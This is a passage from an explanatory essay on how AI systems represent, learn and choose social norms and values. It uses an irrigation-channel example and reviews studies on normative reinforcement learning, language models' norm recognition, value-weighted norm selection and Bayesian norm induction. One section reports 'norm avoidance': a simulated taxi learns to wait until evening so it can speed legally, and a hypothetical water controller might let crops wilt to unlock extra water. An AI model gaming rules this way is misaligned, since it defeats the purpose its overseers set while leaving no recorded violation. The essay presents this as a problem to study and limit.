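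A model therefore has to represent the authority to classify actions. Suppose a committee of upstream families replaces the ditch boss and starts classifying their own night-time taking as "maintenance". The boycotts could stop within a week, although the payoffs have not changed and most households still regard the practice as theft. An engineer who had modelled only the turn norm and the households' preferences would not have predicted this. The model also needs to include who may issue a ruling, how they are chosen and whether the households still act on their rulings. The program could express part of this as another counts-as rule, under which a ruling by the elected ditch boss counts as the channel's verdict.

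The controller could gain this authority without anyone intending it. If it publishes a list of violations every morning and the neighbours start using the list to decide whom to help, a family could lose its partners for the spring because of a faulty sensor.

*Alignment is social*, the abstract of a talk at the machine-learning conference ICML, applies the same idea to AI systems. It criticises methods that start from individual preferences, even if designers then combine the preferences of many people. On this view, human societies classify conduct as acceptable or unacceptable through formal and informal institutions, and get people to behave well by holding them to those classifications. This is a good objection to treating a reward model as a model of a group's norms, but it does not remove the problems of voting, because the households still need some way to choose the ditch boss.

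### A learning agent with a judge

A program that checks rules cannot by itself work out how to do a task well in an uncertain environment. A reinforcement learning agent can, by trying out actions and learning which ones bring the most reward, but it may learn to break rules along the way. Alcaraz combines the two by having a judge made of written rules advise the learning agent on right and wrong, as Jiminy Cricket advises Pinocchio in the children's story.

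Alcaraz's main example is a self-driving taxi that wants to pick up a passenger in a city. After each of its actions, the judge works as follows:

1. The program turns the taxi's surroundings into facts, such as "stopped", "on the road" and "parking within 40 metres".
2. Models of the stakeholders, which Alcaraz calls avatars, use counts-as rules to turn the facts into arguments about each norm. The taxi company's avatar contributes the argument that taxis may stop on the road. The police's avatar replies that there is a parking spot nearby.
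3. The judge accepts every argument that nothing attacks, discards the arguments that these attack, and repeats this with what remains. Nothing attacks the argument about the parking spot, so the taxi company's exception falls and the ban on stopping stands.
4. If the taxi has broken a norm that stands, it receives a violation signal of −1, separately from its reward.

The taxi learns to estimate both the reward and the number of violations that will follow from each action. It first keeps only the actions with the fewest expected violations, and then picks the one with the highest reward:

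| Action | Expected reward | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on the road | 100 | 1 |
| Drive on at 70 km/h | 80 | 1 |
| Drive on at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| Drive on at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |

The taxi therefore drives to the parking spot at 50 km/h. Subtracting a penalty from the reward for each violation would be simpler, but then a large enough reward could make a violation worthwhile. Alcaraz's method treats the task as an objective to pursue within the limits the norms set, and designers can treat values in the same way.

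Alcaraz tested this with a simulated taxi on a grid of 100 squares, with three norms and two stakeholders. After two million learning steps, the taxi earned a reward of 77 out of a possible 79 without violating any norms. A version that tolerated one violation took a short cut across the pavement and earned more.

In another version of the test, the taxi was allowed to speed if it was running late with a passenger in the evening, and there was no penalty for waiting before the pick-up. It learned to wait until evening so that it could drive fast. Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance and devotes a chapter to limiting it. On the channel, a controller allowed to give extra water to dying crops might learn to let a field wilt first. This would break no rule, so it wouldn't appear in a log of violations.

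The parts worked together in tests on a small problem, though people still had to supply the norms, the facts and most of the arguments. Alcaraz also presents an algorithm that extracts exceptions from records of behaviour, but someone has to give it the norms first.

### Can language models recognise norms?

Language models might save some of this work, because they can read an ordinary description of a scene. *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu, 2026) tested five models on short stories about five everyday norms, such as knocking before entering and not littering. Each norm had six stories, in which someone followed or broke it and bystanders reacted in different ways. The models answered eight questions about each story, such as whether anyone had broken the norm and whether anyone had scolded the violator.

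On average, the models' answers matched the human answers 95% of the time for written stories and 84% for comic-strip versions. GPT-4o did best, with 98.75% and 92.5%. The hardest stories, with a median accuracy of 75%, were those in which a bystander also punished people who had failed to punish the violator. A controller would need to understand such cases on a channel where neighbours enforce the norms. The scores were high partly because the stories were easy, since a bystander's scolding is a strong hint that someone has broken a norm.

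Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues (2026) removed such hints in *Where Norms and References Collide*. Their models had to work out which object a person meant by an ambiguous request. Someone who is cooking and asks for "the spatula" probably wants a clean one, while someone washing up probably wants a dirty one. The researchers wrote 120 scenes, showed them to 210 people, and kept the 51 in which the intended object got the most votes or tied for the most. They then generated 9,000 variants from these scenes.

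GPT-4.1, the best model, chose the intended object in 57% of the scenes. Adding a description of the scene in a formal language raised this to 60%, and also listing the norms raised it to 99.6%. The model could apply the norms almost perfectly and mainly had trouble telling which ones were relevant. People also disagreed, which makes the model's 57% less of a failure. Depending on the norm, 31–65% of their answers picked the intended object alone, and many others included it among several.

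Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better on familiar norms. Unfamiliar norms are a harder test. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) placed a model in a group that refused to share its reasoning with anyone who broke an unstated rule, such as a rule to replace "because" with a made-up word. Models that picked up the rule tended to copy other members' personal quirks as well. They did so even under a strict word limit, when copying a quirk could mean writing a sonnet before answering the question. A controller with this fault might treat one farmer's habit of opening her gate at dawn as a rule for everyone on the channel.

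### What written rules do better, and what they leave out

The jump to 99.6% is a good reason to write norms down even if a language model will apply them. Written rules also cover situations that have never occurred. In a traffic example from *Differentiable Modal Logic for Multi-Agent Diagnosis, Orchestration and Communication* (2026), a program learned from law-abiding drivers, who never entered a crossing with a pedestrian closer than three metres. The data therefore contained no examples of what happens at shorter distances, and an expert's written rule filled the gap. Similarly, if no household has ever fouled the drinking water, a controller cannot learn from the gate records that this is forbidden.

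A household that loses an hour of water can also ask which rule it broke and which sensor reading the program relied on. If the households change the rule at a meeting, an engineer can update the program that evening without collecting new examples.

These advantages depend on translating ordinary language into code correctly. *DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models apply tax law, airline baggage rules, immigration rules and housing law, in some tests by writing a program that a separate solver ran. The best score was 44.4% on the hardest tax calculations and, when the model had seen worked examples, about 91% on hard baggage cases. Many of the programs ran without an error message but gave the wrong answer. People can inspect such a program, but someone has to do it, and the households may not know how.

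Even a perfect translation of the bylaws into code covers only the cases their writers thought of. Suppose a family's barn catches fire and they open their gate out of turn to fill buckets. The bylaws make an exception for floods but not for fires, so the controller records a theft and takes an hour from the family's next turn. The neighbours would probably see at once that the turn norm exists to share water fairly between crops, and that nobody meant it to stop a family from saving its barn, but the program has no record of the norm's purpose.

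## Choosing norms by the values they promote

To handle cases like the barn fire, the controller needs a norm's purpose as well as the norm. The model by Sileno and Zurek, which treats norms as constraints and values as objectives, has room for both. In a situation s, the controller works out which acts the norms allow, called the acceptable region AR, and picks the best of them:

a*(s) = the act a with the highest v(s, a), subject to (s, a) ∈ AR

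Here v(s, a) measures how well act a serves a value in situation s. The engineers must also decide how to treat acts that no norm mentions. They can count every act that is not forbidden as acceptable, or only those that the norms expressly permit or require.

The norms about turns and cattle troughs conflict when a trough runs dry during someone else's turn. No act is then acceptable, so the region is empty, which Sileno and Zurek call an unresolved normative conflict. The formula doesn't determine which norm should take priority, and since doing nothing is also a choice, someone has to decide.

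In the barn fire the region is not empty, because the bylaws allow the family to leave its gate shut. The formula therefore picks the best acceptable act, letting the barn burn. To do better, the controller must sometimes go outside the region. Sileno and Zurek mention the option of overriding a norm only when this would gain enough value or prevent enough harm. A burning barn would pass almost any threshold, but with a threshold low enough to cover a wilting bean patch, the controller would override the turn norm too often for it to have much effect.

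### How the weights decide

Usually several values are at stake, and the controller has to combine them into one score. Most researchers use a weighted sum, although philosophers dispute whether values can be weighed on one scale at all. Suppose the engineers score equal turns (E) and crop need (N) as follows:

| | Equality | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Equal turns (E) | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Crop need (N) | 0.5 | 0.9 |

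If equality has weight w and harvest has weight 1 − w, the totals are:

- E: 0.9w + 0.5(1 − w) = 0.5 + 0.4w
- N: 0.5w + 0.9(1 − w) = 0.9 − 0.4w

E wins if w is above one half, and N wins if it is below. With w = 0.51, E totals 0.704 and N totals 0.696, and with w = 0.49 the totals swap. The households could agree on every score in the table and still disagree about the rule, because choosing w is the moral decision.

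A weight also means little without the scale it multiplies. Engineers often rescale each value so that the worst option gets 0 and the best gets 1. If they did this only for harvest, E would total 0.9w and N would total 1 − 0.5w, so E would win only if w were above 0.71. A household that had chosen w = 0.6 to get equal turns would get crop need instead.

Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, similarly warn that knowing only how someone weights their values can lead to a wrong guess about what they will choose. In their example, a driver gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability but prefers the slower of two routes because it saves so much fuel.

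### Computing the best set of norms

With two complete rules, the sums are easy to do by hand. A set of bylaws may contain dozens of norms, some of which exclude each other. Serramia, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2023), in *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms*, compute which combination best fits a society's values:

1. *Value judgement function.* For each value and each act, two numbers between −1 and 1 state how praiseworthy it is to do the act (α⁺) and to skip it (α⁻). An act can't be praiseworthy both to do and to skip.
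2. *Norm promotion function.* An obligation to do the act promotes the value by (α⁺ − α⁻)/2. A prohibition gets the same number with the opposite sign. A permission gets a fraction of the obligation's number, and the decision-maker chooses the fraction.
3. *Optimisation.* Each value has a weight. The program multiplies each norm's promotion of a value by that weight and adds up the results. A standard solver then finds the set of norms with the highest total, leaving out any set in which two norms are incompatible or one makes another redundant.

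In their running example, people come across litter on their way somewhere. Civility ranks above timeliness, and a formula turns this ranking into weights of 2 for civility and 1 for timeliness.

| Norm | Civility | Timeliness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| You must clean up litter in your way | 0.4 | −0.5 | 0.3 |
| You must clean up all litter you see | 0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| You may kick litter aside | −1 | 1 | −1 |

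The norms exclude each other, so the solver picks the first. But the ranking of values doesn't determine whether anyone has to clean up litter, because other weights would respect the ranking equally well and give different results. If civility counted more than five times as much as timeliness, people would have to clean up all the litter they saw. If it counted less than 1.25 times as much, all three totals would be zero or negative, and the society would do at least as well with no norm.

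Serramia and colleagues also apply the method to answers from the 2017 European Values Study, a large survey. They consider two values, religion and permissiveness, and ask whether Sweden, Albania and the Czech Republic should permit or prohibit adoption by same-sex couples and divorce. The weight of religion is the share of respondents who said religion was important to them, which was 31% in Sweden, 72% in Albania and 22% in the Czech Republic. The judgement of each act under religion is the average answer those respondents gave to a related question. The remaining respondents' answers determine the weight and judgements for permissiveness. The method recommends permitting both acts in Sweden and the Czech Republic and prohibiting both in Albania.

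These results depend little on values, because multiplying each group's average answer by its share of the population gives roughly the average answer of the whole population, as an opinion poll would. In Albania the less religious respondents also tended to answer negatively, so the program treats permissiveness as a value that counts against permission. The adoption norm is based on a survey question about whether homosexual couples are as good parents as other couples, not about whether the law should let them adopt. Serramia and colleagues offer the case as an illustration. It shows that the recommended norms vary with the inputs, but it gives no reason to think that an Albanian couple who want to adopt should accept the result.

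Another drawback of adding up scores is that several mediocre norms can together outscore one important norm, as Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar describe in *Value-aligned AI*. Suppose a ban on irrigation at night would keep the village supplied with drinking water and scores 2, while five separate permissions to water gardens at night, all incompatible with the ban, score 0.5 each. The permissions total 2.5, so the program would choose them over the ban, and the village would run short of drinking water.

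Their remedy is to use rankings instead of numbers. The decision-maker ranks the values and specifies which norms promote which values, and the program uses this to rank the norms. It then compares sets of norms by their highest-ranked members first, so no number of garden permissions can outweigh the drinking water. However, as with any strict order, a slight gain at the top of the ranking outweighs any loss further down.

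### Trying out norms in a simulation

In both of these methods, someone judges in advance how well each norm serves each value. Montes and Sierra (2022), in *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems*, judge norms by their outcomes instead. They simulate a society under a set of norms, measure how far the result promotes a value, and search for the norms that do best. The norms can have adjustable settings, such as the rate of a tax.

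On the channel, the setting could be the share of water that goes by equal turns, with crop need deciding the rest. Suppose engineers simulate many dry summers and get these (invented) averages:

| Share that goes by equal turns | Equality | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| None (rule N) | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Half | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| All (rule E) | 0.9 | 0.5 |

The mixed rule scores 0.8 whatever the weights are. N beats it only if equality's weight is below a quarter, and E beats it only if that weight is above three quarters. Searching among settings can therefore find a compromise that was not on the original list, and households that disagree about the weights may still agree on the rule. But this depends on the results of the simulated summers. If the mixed rule had scored 0.6 on both values, no weighting would have favoured it.

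Montes and Sierra also measure how much each norm contributes to the result, using the Shapley value from game theory. This is the norm's average effect when the norms are added one at a time, taken over every possible order. Suppose the equality score is 0.2 with no norms, 0.5 with turns alone, 0.2 with fines alone and 0.8 with both. Turns add 0.3 if they come first and 0.6 if they come second, which averages 0.45. Fines add nothing if they come first and 0.3 if they come second, which averages 0.15, so testing fines alone would miss their contribution.

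A norm's effect on a value can also be measured in different ways. Barez and Torr (2023), in *Measuring Value Alignment*, build on a formula by Sierra and colleagues (2021) that measures how much better or worse things get at each step. They calculate the average change per step for every course of events that a norm allows, then average over all the courses. In their example, a car is safe, unsafe or in an accident. If it must always drive slowly, it stays safe and nothing changes, so the norm scores 0 for safety. If it may drive fast when safe, safety can fall by 0.2 when the car becomes unsafe and by another 0.4 when it crashes. The average over four possible courses of events is about −0.22.

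The comparison gives the result one would hope for, but the measure has two weaknesses. Barez and Torr treat every course of events as equally likely, for simplicity, so a norm under which one trip in a thousand ends in a crash can score the same as one under which half do. The measure also counts only changes, not levels. If the newest family on the channel gets no water in any week of the summer, nothing changes from week to week, so seniority scores 0 for equality, the same as a perfectly equal division. Measuring the state of the society at the end avoids this second problem.

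With several values, engineers can also delay choosing weights. In *Multi-Value Alignment in Normative Multi-Agent System*, Riad, de Carvalho and Golpayegani (2023) search for settings that serve all the values at once, including values that conflict and values that only some groups hold. Such a search can return several options, each of which does better than another on one value only by doing worse on a different one. The households would then choose between actual schedules, which is probably easier than choosing between weights.

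A simulation shows only the effects that somebody built into it. If the engineers track only water and crops, they will not see that families who resent the rule stop helping to clear silt, or that some families plant thirstier crops because the thirstiest crops get water first. Modellers can add such effects. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, for instance, note that transitions in their models can include the chance that someone who breaks a norm is caught and punished. But an engineer has to think of each effect first, so harm from effects that nobody anticipated will not appear in the simulation.

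A better answer is to treat the simulation as a forecast. The households could adopt the winning rule for one summer and compare the harvest, the complaints and the attendance at silt clearing with the engineers' predictions. This is slower, and somebody would have a bad summer if the forecast was wrong. But it would supply evidence that this research mostly lacks, since Barez and Torr say that nobody has yet tested their formalism in practice.

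### Learning the weights from choices

Because so much depends on the weights, researchers have tried to infer them from people's choices. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025) used a Swiss survey in which 388 train travellers each chose between two routes nine times. They assumed that three values guided these choices: saving time, saving money and comfort.

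Their program learns to score routes and group travellers at the same time. A neural network scores each route on each value, and these scores must agree with definitions that the researchers supply. For example, a cheaper route always scores higher on saving money. The program sorts the travellers into groups, each with its own weights for the three values. It assigns each traveller to the group whose weights best predict that traveller's choices, adjusts the weights to fit the new members, and repeats. It occasionally makes random changes, in case a very different grouping fits better.

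A single set of weights matched 80.7% of the average traveller's choices, and three sets matched 84.5%:

| Group | Travellers (about) | Main weights | Trips that stand out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 262 | Comfort 92% | None |
| Time | 88 | Time 70%, comfort 26% | Business: 23%, against 9% overall |
| Cost | 38 | Cost 89% | Shopping: 16%, against 8% overall |

The program was not given the purpose of the trips, so it is encouraging that the groups differ in ways that make sense. However, the researchers chose the number of groups. They tried maximums from 2 to 12, and the program always used the maximum. Two groups scored best on their measure of how distinct the groups were and how well they fit their members, but the researchers preferred three because two groups hardly predicted choices better than one.

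It is also doubtful that the groups represent values. The same person may choose the fast train on a business trip because the employer pays, and the cheap one when going shopping on Saturday. The popularity of comfort may be partly an artefact. The researchers defined comfort as fewer changes and less time between trains, and when a route was better on only one of these, they let the network determine which route was more comfortable. This happened in 28% of cases, and they suspect that the network rated comfort to fit choices that the other values could not explain.

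For comparison, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues trained a network of the same design without any values, using one score for all the travellers, and it matched 96.4% of the choices. Differences between travellers therefore can't explain most of the errors made with three groups. The researchers conclude that people's preferences are more complex than a weighted sum of simple values, and they accept the lower accuracy in return for a model that people can understand. That may be a good trade-off for a controller that has to explain its decisions, but the explanations will sometimes be wrong.

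Their 2026 study of individuals used simulated people, so the researchers knew the true weight each person gave to each value. Some were firefighters who balanced professional practice against saving lives above all else. Others were drivers on part of Shanghai's road network who cared about fuel, comfort and speed. The program first learned from comparisons how to score behaviour on each value, then searched for the weights that reproduced each person's behaviour. It correctly predicted which of two random courses of action a person would prefer more than 99% of the time for the firefighters and 95% to 99.8% for the drivers.

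Even so, the program sometimes got the drivers' values wrong. One driver gave no weight to saving fuel, 33% to comfort and 67% to speed, but the program estimated 15%, 41% and 45%. Fast roads in this network also tend to save fuel, so both sets of weights lead to much the same routes. The error would matter if the city opened a fast road where cars burned more fuel.

*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), by Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, extends the grouping method to sequences of decisions and learns a way of acting for each group. It also uses simulated societies, so the test on Swiss travellers remains the main one with real people.

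### Who supplies the values

All these methods start from a list of values that the modeller supplies, and an omission can decide the outcome. Suppose seniority (S) scores 0.2 on equality and 0.4 on harvest, worse than equal turns and crop need on both. No weighting of these two values can select it. If the engineers add a third value, honouring old claims, on which S scores 1 and the other two rules score 0.1, then with equal weights S wins by 0.53 to 0.50, so the three households that favour seniority would have good reason to question who chose the values.

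Defenders of these methods can reply that the modeller need not choose the values and scores alone. Researchers can find out which values matter to people in a given setting, for example from surveys and conversations, and people can supply the scores by comparing options. The decision-maker can also use rough labels instead of numbers, as Serramia and colleagues recommend. These steps make the inputs less arbitrary, though somebody still has to decide when the list of values is complete. The more convincing reply is that once the engineers publish the list, the scores and the range of weights for which each rule wins, people can challenge the list as they would a list of voters.

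Learning the scores from people's comparisons also requires that people roughly agree on what each value means. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assume this agreement but concede that it may fail, for example in a multicultural society. It could fail even among nine neighbours, if some take equality to mean equal hours for every household and others take it to mean equal water for every person. If the program fitted one equality score to both sets of answers, it could end up promoting a kind of equality that neither group believes in.

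## Learning norms from what people do

A newcomer to the channel has no list of norms or values to start from, so she has to watch her neighbours and work out what they expect of her. Much of what she sees has nothing to do with norms. One family opens its gate at dawn out of habit, another leaves its gate shut because its field is wet, and a third leaves its gate shut because it is someone else's turn. A controller that learns from gate records must also work out which parts of the behaviour a norm explains.

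Looking for behaviour that most of a group shares isn't enough to identify its norms. When female fruit flies watch another female mate, they come to prefer males of the same colour as her partner, and these preferences can become local traditions. *Normative Expectations in Human and Nonhuman Animals* uses this case to ask whether socially learned conformity is enough for a norm, which would imply that fruit flies have norms about colour.

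Behaviour that self-interest does not explain is a more promising clue. If a household keeps its gate shut when its field is dry and it could take water unseen, that is good evidence of a norm. The same behaviour is very little evidence when the field is already wet, because the household has no need for the water.

### Norm-augmented Markov games

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) built a formal model on this idea in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*. They started from a Markov game, in which several agents act step by step, changing the state of the world and each collecting rewards. They then added norms, a penalty for breaking them, and beliefs about the norms.

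In this model, a norm is a yes-or-no test on an agent's history, the record of what it has done and in which situations. The test returns 0 if the history complies and 1 if it violates the norm. A prohibition specifies an action and a result the action must not have, such as moving onto a square that holds someone else's apples. An obligation has a trigger, a goal and a deadline. For example, when more than 30% of the river is dirty, a cleaner must clean it within 20 steps.

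Each agent begins with a prior, which gives every possible norm a probability of being one that nearly everybody follows. It then updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule as it watches the others:

new P(norm) ∝ P(what the others did, if the norm holds) × old P(norm)

To work out how likely an action is, the agent assumes that others choose each action with a probability proportional to e^(value of the action), and that a norm lowers the value of breaking it. Suppose that opening the gate at night is worth 2 to a household with a dry field, leaving it shut is worth 0, and breaking the turn norm would cost the household 3. The probabilities are then:

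| | Opens its gate | Leaves it shut |
|---|---|---|
| No norm | 88% | 12% |
| Turn norm | 27% | 73% |

A household is about six times as likely to leave its gate shut if the norm holds. An observer who starts by giving the norm a 5% chance will raise this to 24% after one night with the gate shut, 66% after two, 92% after three and 99% after four. A theft on the fifth night would lower it only to 96%, because people sometimes break norms that exist. If the field is so wet that more water would ruin the crop, the household would almost certainly leave its gate shut anyway, so a shut gate hardly changes the estimate.

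When an agent chooses its own actions, it subtracts the expected cost of breaking norms from its reward:

adjusted reward = reward − sum over norms of P(norm) × cost of breaking it × (1 if the action breaks it, otherwise 0)

Planning with many uncertain norms is slow, so in the main learning experiment the agent obeyed every norm whose probability had reached 95%.

The method depends on knowing what the others want. If nobody in a family can work at night, opening the gate is worth nothing to them, and an observer who assumes that it is worth 2 will wrongly conclude that they leave it closed to obey a norm. *Multi-Agent Norm Perception and Induction in Distributed Healthcare* (2024) also infers norms from behaviour that does not seem to benefit the agent, so it is open to the same mistake. The agents' beliefs are also simpler than those in Bicchieri's definition, because the agents learn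 what others do but have no separate belief about what others think one ought to do.

### What the learner got wrong

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan tested the model in a simulated world with apple orchards and a river. Apples grow back more slowly as the river gets dirty, and agents can clean the river, eat apples or pay one another with them. Three experienced agents followed five norms, and a newcomer watched them for 300 steps while collecting apples itself. The newcomer started with a list of 68 candidate norms and gave each a 5% chance of being one of the group's norms. The researchers ran each version of the experiment 13 times.

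By the end, the newcomer had accepted 83% of the five real norms (its recall), but only 32% of the norms it had accepted were real (its precision). It had accepted roughly 13 norms, of which about four were real. Precision fell as the newcomer saw more evidence. A quarter of the way through, precision was 47% and recall was 25%.

One cause was that some situations never arose. The agents cleaned the river regularly, so the newcomer never saw anyone walking about when it was more than 55% dirty, and concluded that walking about then was forbidden. On the channel, a program might likewise infer that nobody may open a gate when the silt is knee-deep, although the households just clear the silt before it gets that deep.

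Another cause was overlap between the candidate norms. A cleaner who must clean the river when it is over 30% dirty must also clean it when it is over 40% dirty, and the list contained six weaker versions of this rule. The program updated each norm separately, so accepting the real rule did not make it less likely to accept the others. These errors are fairly harmless, since anyone who follows the real rule also follows the weaker ones. The precision figure therefore somewhat understates how well the program learned.

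The newcomer also missed a real norm, which required the farmer to pay the cleaner. It gave this norm an average probability of only 40% after 300 steps. To pay, the farmer had to catch up with the cleaner, and often failed to do so in time. The newcomer could not tell a farmer who was trying to pay from one who had no duty to. A controller could make the same mistake about an elderly farmer who is always late to close his gate because he walks slowly.

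Even so, the newcomer learned most of the norms within 300 steps, while earlier methods based on trial and error needed millions. This comparison slightly overstates the newcomer's advantage, because all five norms were on its list from the start, and someone who joins a real community has no such list.

Duties were also harder to pass on than prohibitions. In another experiment, inexperienced agents replaced those that died. A ban on picking too many apples survived even when each agent lived for only 50 steps, but duties disappeared even when agents lived for 600. Only two agents had each role, so a young cleaner had just one older cleaner to learn from. The agents also drew a new set of norms to follow every ten steps, so they often abandoned long tasks halfway through. Clearing silt comes up only once a year, so a controller would have few chances to learn who owes whom a day's work.

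Finally, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan put three newcomers together with no established norms. The agents sometimes followed norms that they thought might exist, the others took this as evidence that the norms were real, and the group came to agree on norms that nobody had given them. Many were useless, such as a ban on moving while facing east. The custom of not irrigating on Sundays could have started in a similar way, with a few families resting and the others assuming that rest was required.

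### Pointless rules

Human groups have many rules like this too. In *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018) call a rule "important" if following it directly benefits someone else, and "silly" if it does not. They stress that silly rules can mean a great deal to the people who follow them.

Their main example comes from the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. They use only dark feathers and smoke every part of the arrow over a fire. On nine foraging trips in one season they carried 402 arrows and used nine, because they shot most of their game with a shotgun. An AI system that learned arrow-making by working out what helps an arrow fly would not smoke the feathers, and so would break a norm. The evidence that it is a norm is how the others treat the one man who makes longer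 arrows with bright feathers. They mock him, and he is the only man who does not socialise with the rest of the village.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that groups put up with such rules because they help people find out whether their neighbours enforce rules at all. In their model, members of a group meet at random, and someone breaks a rule whenever the bystander is not a person who punishes violations. If the rule is important, the victim loses 1 when it is broken and gains 1 when it is kept. Members can therefore expect to benefit from belonging to the group only if more than half of them punish violations. They don't know how many do, so they estimate the share from the bystanders they meet, and they can leave the group permanently.

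Suppose a family new to the channel estimates a 60% chance that a neighbour will punish rule-breakers, but its experience is worth only two observations. If the first neighbour it meets does not punish, its estimate falls to 40%, and it may leave a group that works well. A family with the equivalent of 50 observations would lower its estimate only to 59%. Silly rules give newcomers more to observe between the encounters that matter. If the neighbours scold anyone who opens a gate while wearing a hat, a new family soon learns that they would probably scold a thief too.

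The simulated groups had 100 members, 60% of them punishers, but members were unsure of that share. When nine out of ten encounters involved silly rules, about three-quarters of the groups lasted for the whole simulation, with about 50 members on average. Groups with fewer silly rules lost more members. When only 40% were punishers, so that members were better off leaving, groups with many silly rules broke up sooner. Both results hold only if punishers lose little by punishing. When members already knew roughly how many punishers there were, silly rules were only a burden and made groups more likely to collapse.

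According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, an AI system that cannot tell the two kinds of rule apart could make two mistakes. It might expect rules against dangerous driving to vary between places as much as dress codes do. And when it could not follow every rule, it might relax them all equally, making the drinking water less safe so that it could still partly follow the rule about hats.

It is hard for an outsider to tell useful norms from arbitrary ones, though. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), by Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, describes Latin American groups that add a handful of ash to the pot when they cook maize. The cooks generally can't explain this except as a tradition, but the ash helps the body absorb niacin, which prevents pellagra, a potentially fatal disease. A program that looked for a visible benefit would have left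 out the ash. It would be safer for an AI system to follow rules whose purpose it cannot see, at least when doing so has few drawbacks.

A later version of the same study, by Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2021), in *Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, appeared in the journal *PNAS* in 2022. It describes another possible benefit, which is practice. Simulated agents learned by trial and error to collect berries worth 4 points each. One colour was poisonous, and 100 steps after eating it an agent began to get only 1 point per berry. This delay made it hard to discover which berry was to blame. The experiment had three versions:

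- In the first, no berry was taboo.
- In the second, the poisonous berry was taboo. Anyone who ate it changed colour in the eyes of the others. An agent that punished the offender gained 15 points, and the offender lost 35. Punishing an innocent agent cost the punisher 20 points.
- In the third, a harmless berry was taboo as well.

The agents never learned to avoid the poisonous berry without a taboo on eating it. When there was a taboo, they first became good at punishing offenders and only then learned to comply, since a taboo is easier to learn when punishment is quick and reliable. Adding the silly taboo gave them more offenders to practise on early in training. Chasing an offender takes the same skill for both berries, so they also became better at enforcing the taboo that mattered and spent less time poisoned. However, the group's total reward was higher only in the middle of training,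 probably because the silly taboo kept reducing the reward after it had stopped helping the agents learn.

The experiment shows that learning to enforce norms can help a group learn to comply with them. It does not show how a group comes to have a norm, because the researchers chose the taboos, marked the offenders and rewarded agents for punishing them. What someone learns about enforcement may also carry over less easily between human groups. According to *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation*, the informal rules about how to punish vary substantially between societies. For example, someone who has learned to shout at water thieves on one channel may move to another where people consider shouting worse than the theft.

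### Learning from sanctions

The mockery of the Awá arrow-maker suggests that we can also tell norms from habits by watching how people react when someone behaves differently. This works badly for norms that people rarely break. If nobody contaminates the drinking water, nobody gets punished for it, and a program that learns only from reactions will never learn the rule. In a survey of research on detecting norms, Alcaraz lists how to find prohibitions without seeing enforcement as a separate research question, along with how to tell an agent's personal norms from those of its society.

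More recently, *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can learn from sanctions that are easy to see. The researchers put a model into a simulated café, shop or similar place with five to nine other agents. The model had tasks, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving, and everyone was subject to a norm it did not know. The 50 norms were deliberately arbitrary, such as using only a certain door or queueing in a zigzag, so that the model could not recall them from its training. Whenever an agent broke the norm, a red X appeared on that agent. After 200 steps, the researchers tested whether the model could complete new tasks without breaking the norm.

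Claude Opus 5 did best of the models, scoring 55.3%, although it completed 95.7% of its tasks when violations were ignored. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 44.0%, which rose to 90.7% when the researchers told it the norm. As with the ambiguous requests for a spatula, the main difficulty was finding the norm rather than following it. People scored 88%, but this figure uses the best performance on each norm, so it reflects what is possible rather than how well a typical person does.

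The models learned mostly from their own violations, less from those of others, and hardly at all from seeing others comply. At one point GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly believed that agents had to stay more than six squares away from members of other groups. It saw others break this rule 173 times without a penalty, but dropped it only after being penalised itself. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's newcomer made the opposite mistake of inferring too much from what others did. People who took the test said they had relied mainly on watching others, or on both watching others and their own experience. On the channel, a controller that learned the rules only from its own violations would have to take water from many families first.

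Li and colleagues also tested whether a successful model has found the norm or is only copying the other agents. For the eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had mastered, they gave all the other agents an extra habit that nobody punished. The model never mistook the habit for the norm, and its score stayed perfect for six of the eight. This is encouraging, but it covers only norms that the model found easy, in a world where every violation brings an immediate and visible sanction. On a real channel, neighbours may respond to a violation only weeks later, by not turning up to clear silt, without having said anything.

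When Li and colleagues trained a small model to choose permitted actions and judge other agents' actions, its success rate on new norms rose only from 0% to 13.7%. The model still learned almost nothing from how other agents behaved. Larger models might gain more from such training.

### The pedestrian and the vehicle

The crossing experiment by Yang and colleagues looks for norms differently, by comparing good encounters with bad ones. Each of the 96 participants played as both vehicle and pedestrian, against changing, anonymous partners. Both players started a round with 50 points. Each lost about 17 points per second while changing speed, until the 50 were gone, and whoever passed first gained 50. A collision left the vehicle with −100 points and the pedestrian with −150. A pair's total was therefore 150 minus the points they lost by changing speed, regardless of who passed first, or −250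 if they crashed.

The researchers sorted the 3,456 rounds by total score and by who passed first, with collisions as a separate category. They then measured three features:

| Principle | Measure | In the best rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome predictability | Entropy of the predicted outcome, added up over the round | Below 5.27 |
| Value alignment | Sum of the players' social value orientations | Close to 90° |
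| Advantage awareness | Starting positions, starting speeds and collision penalties | The player with the advantage tends to go first |

To measure predictability, they trained a network to estimate the chances of three outcomes from the last second of play: the pedestrian passes first, the vehicle passes first, or they collide. If these chances are p₁, p₂ and p₃, the entropy is

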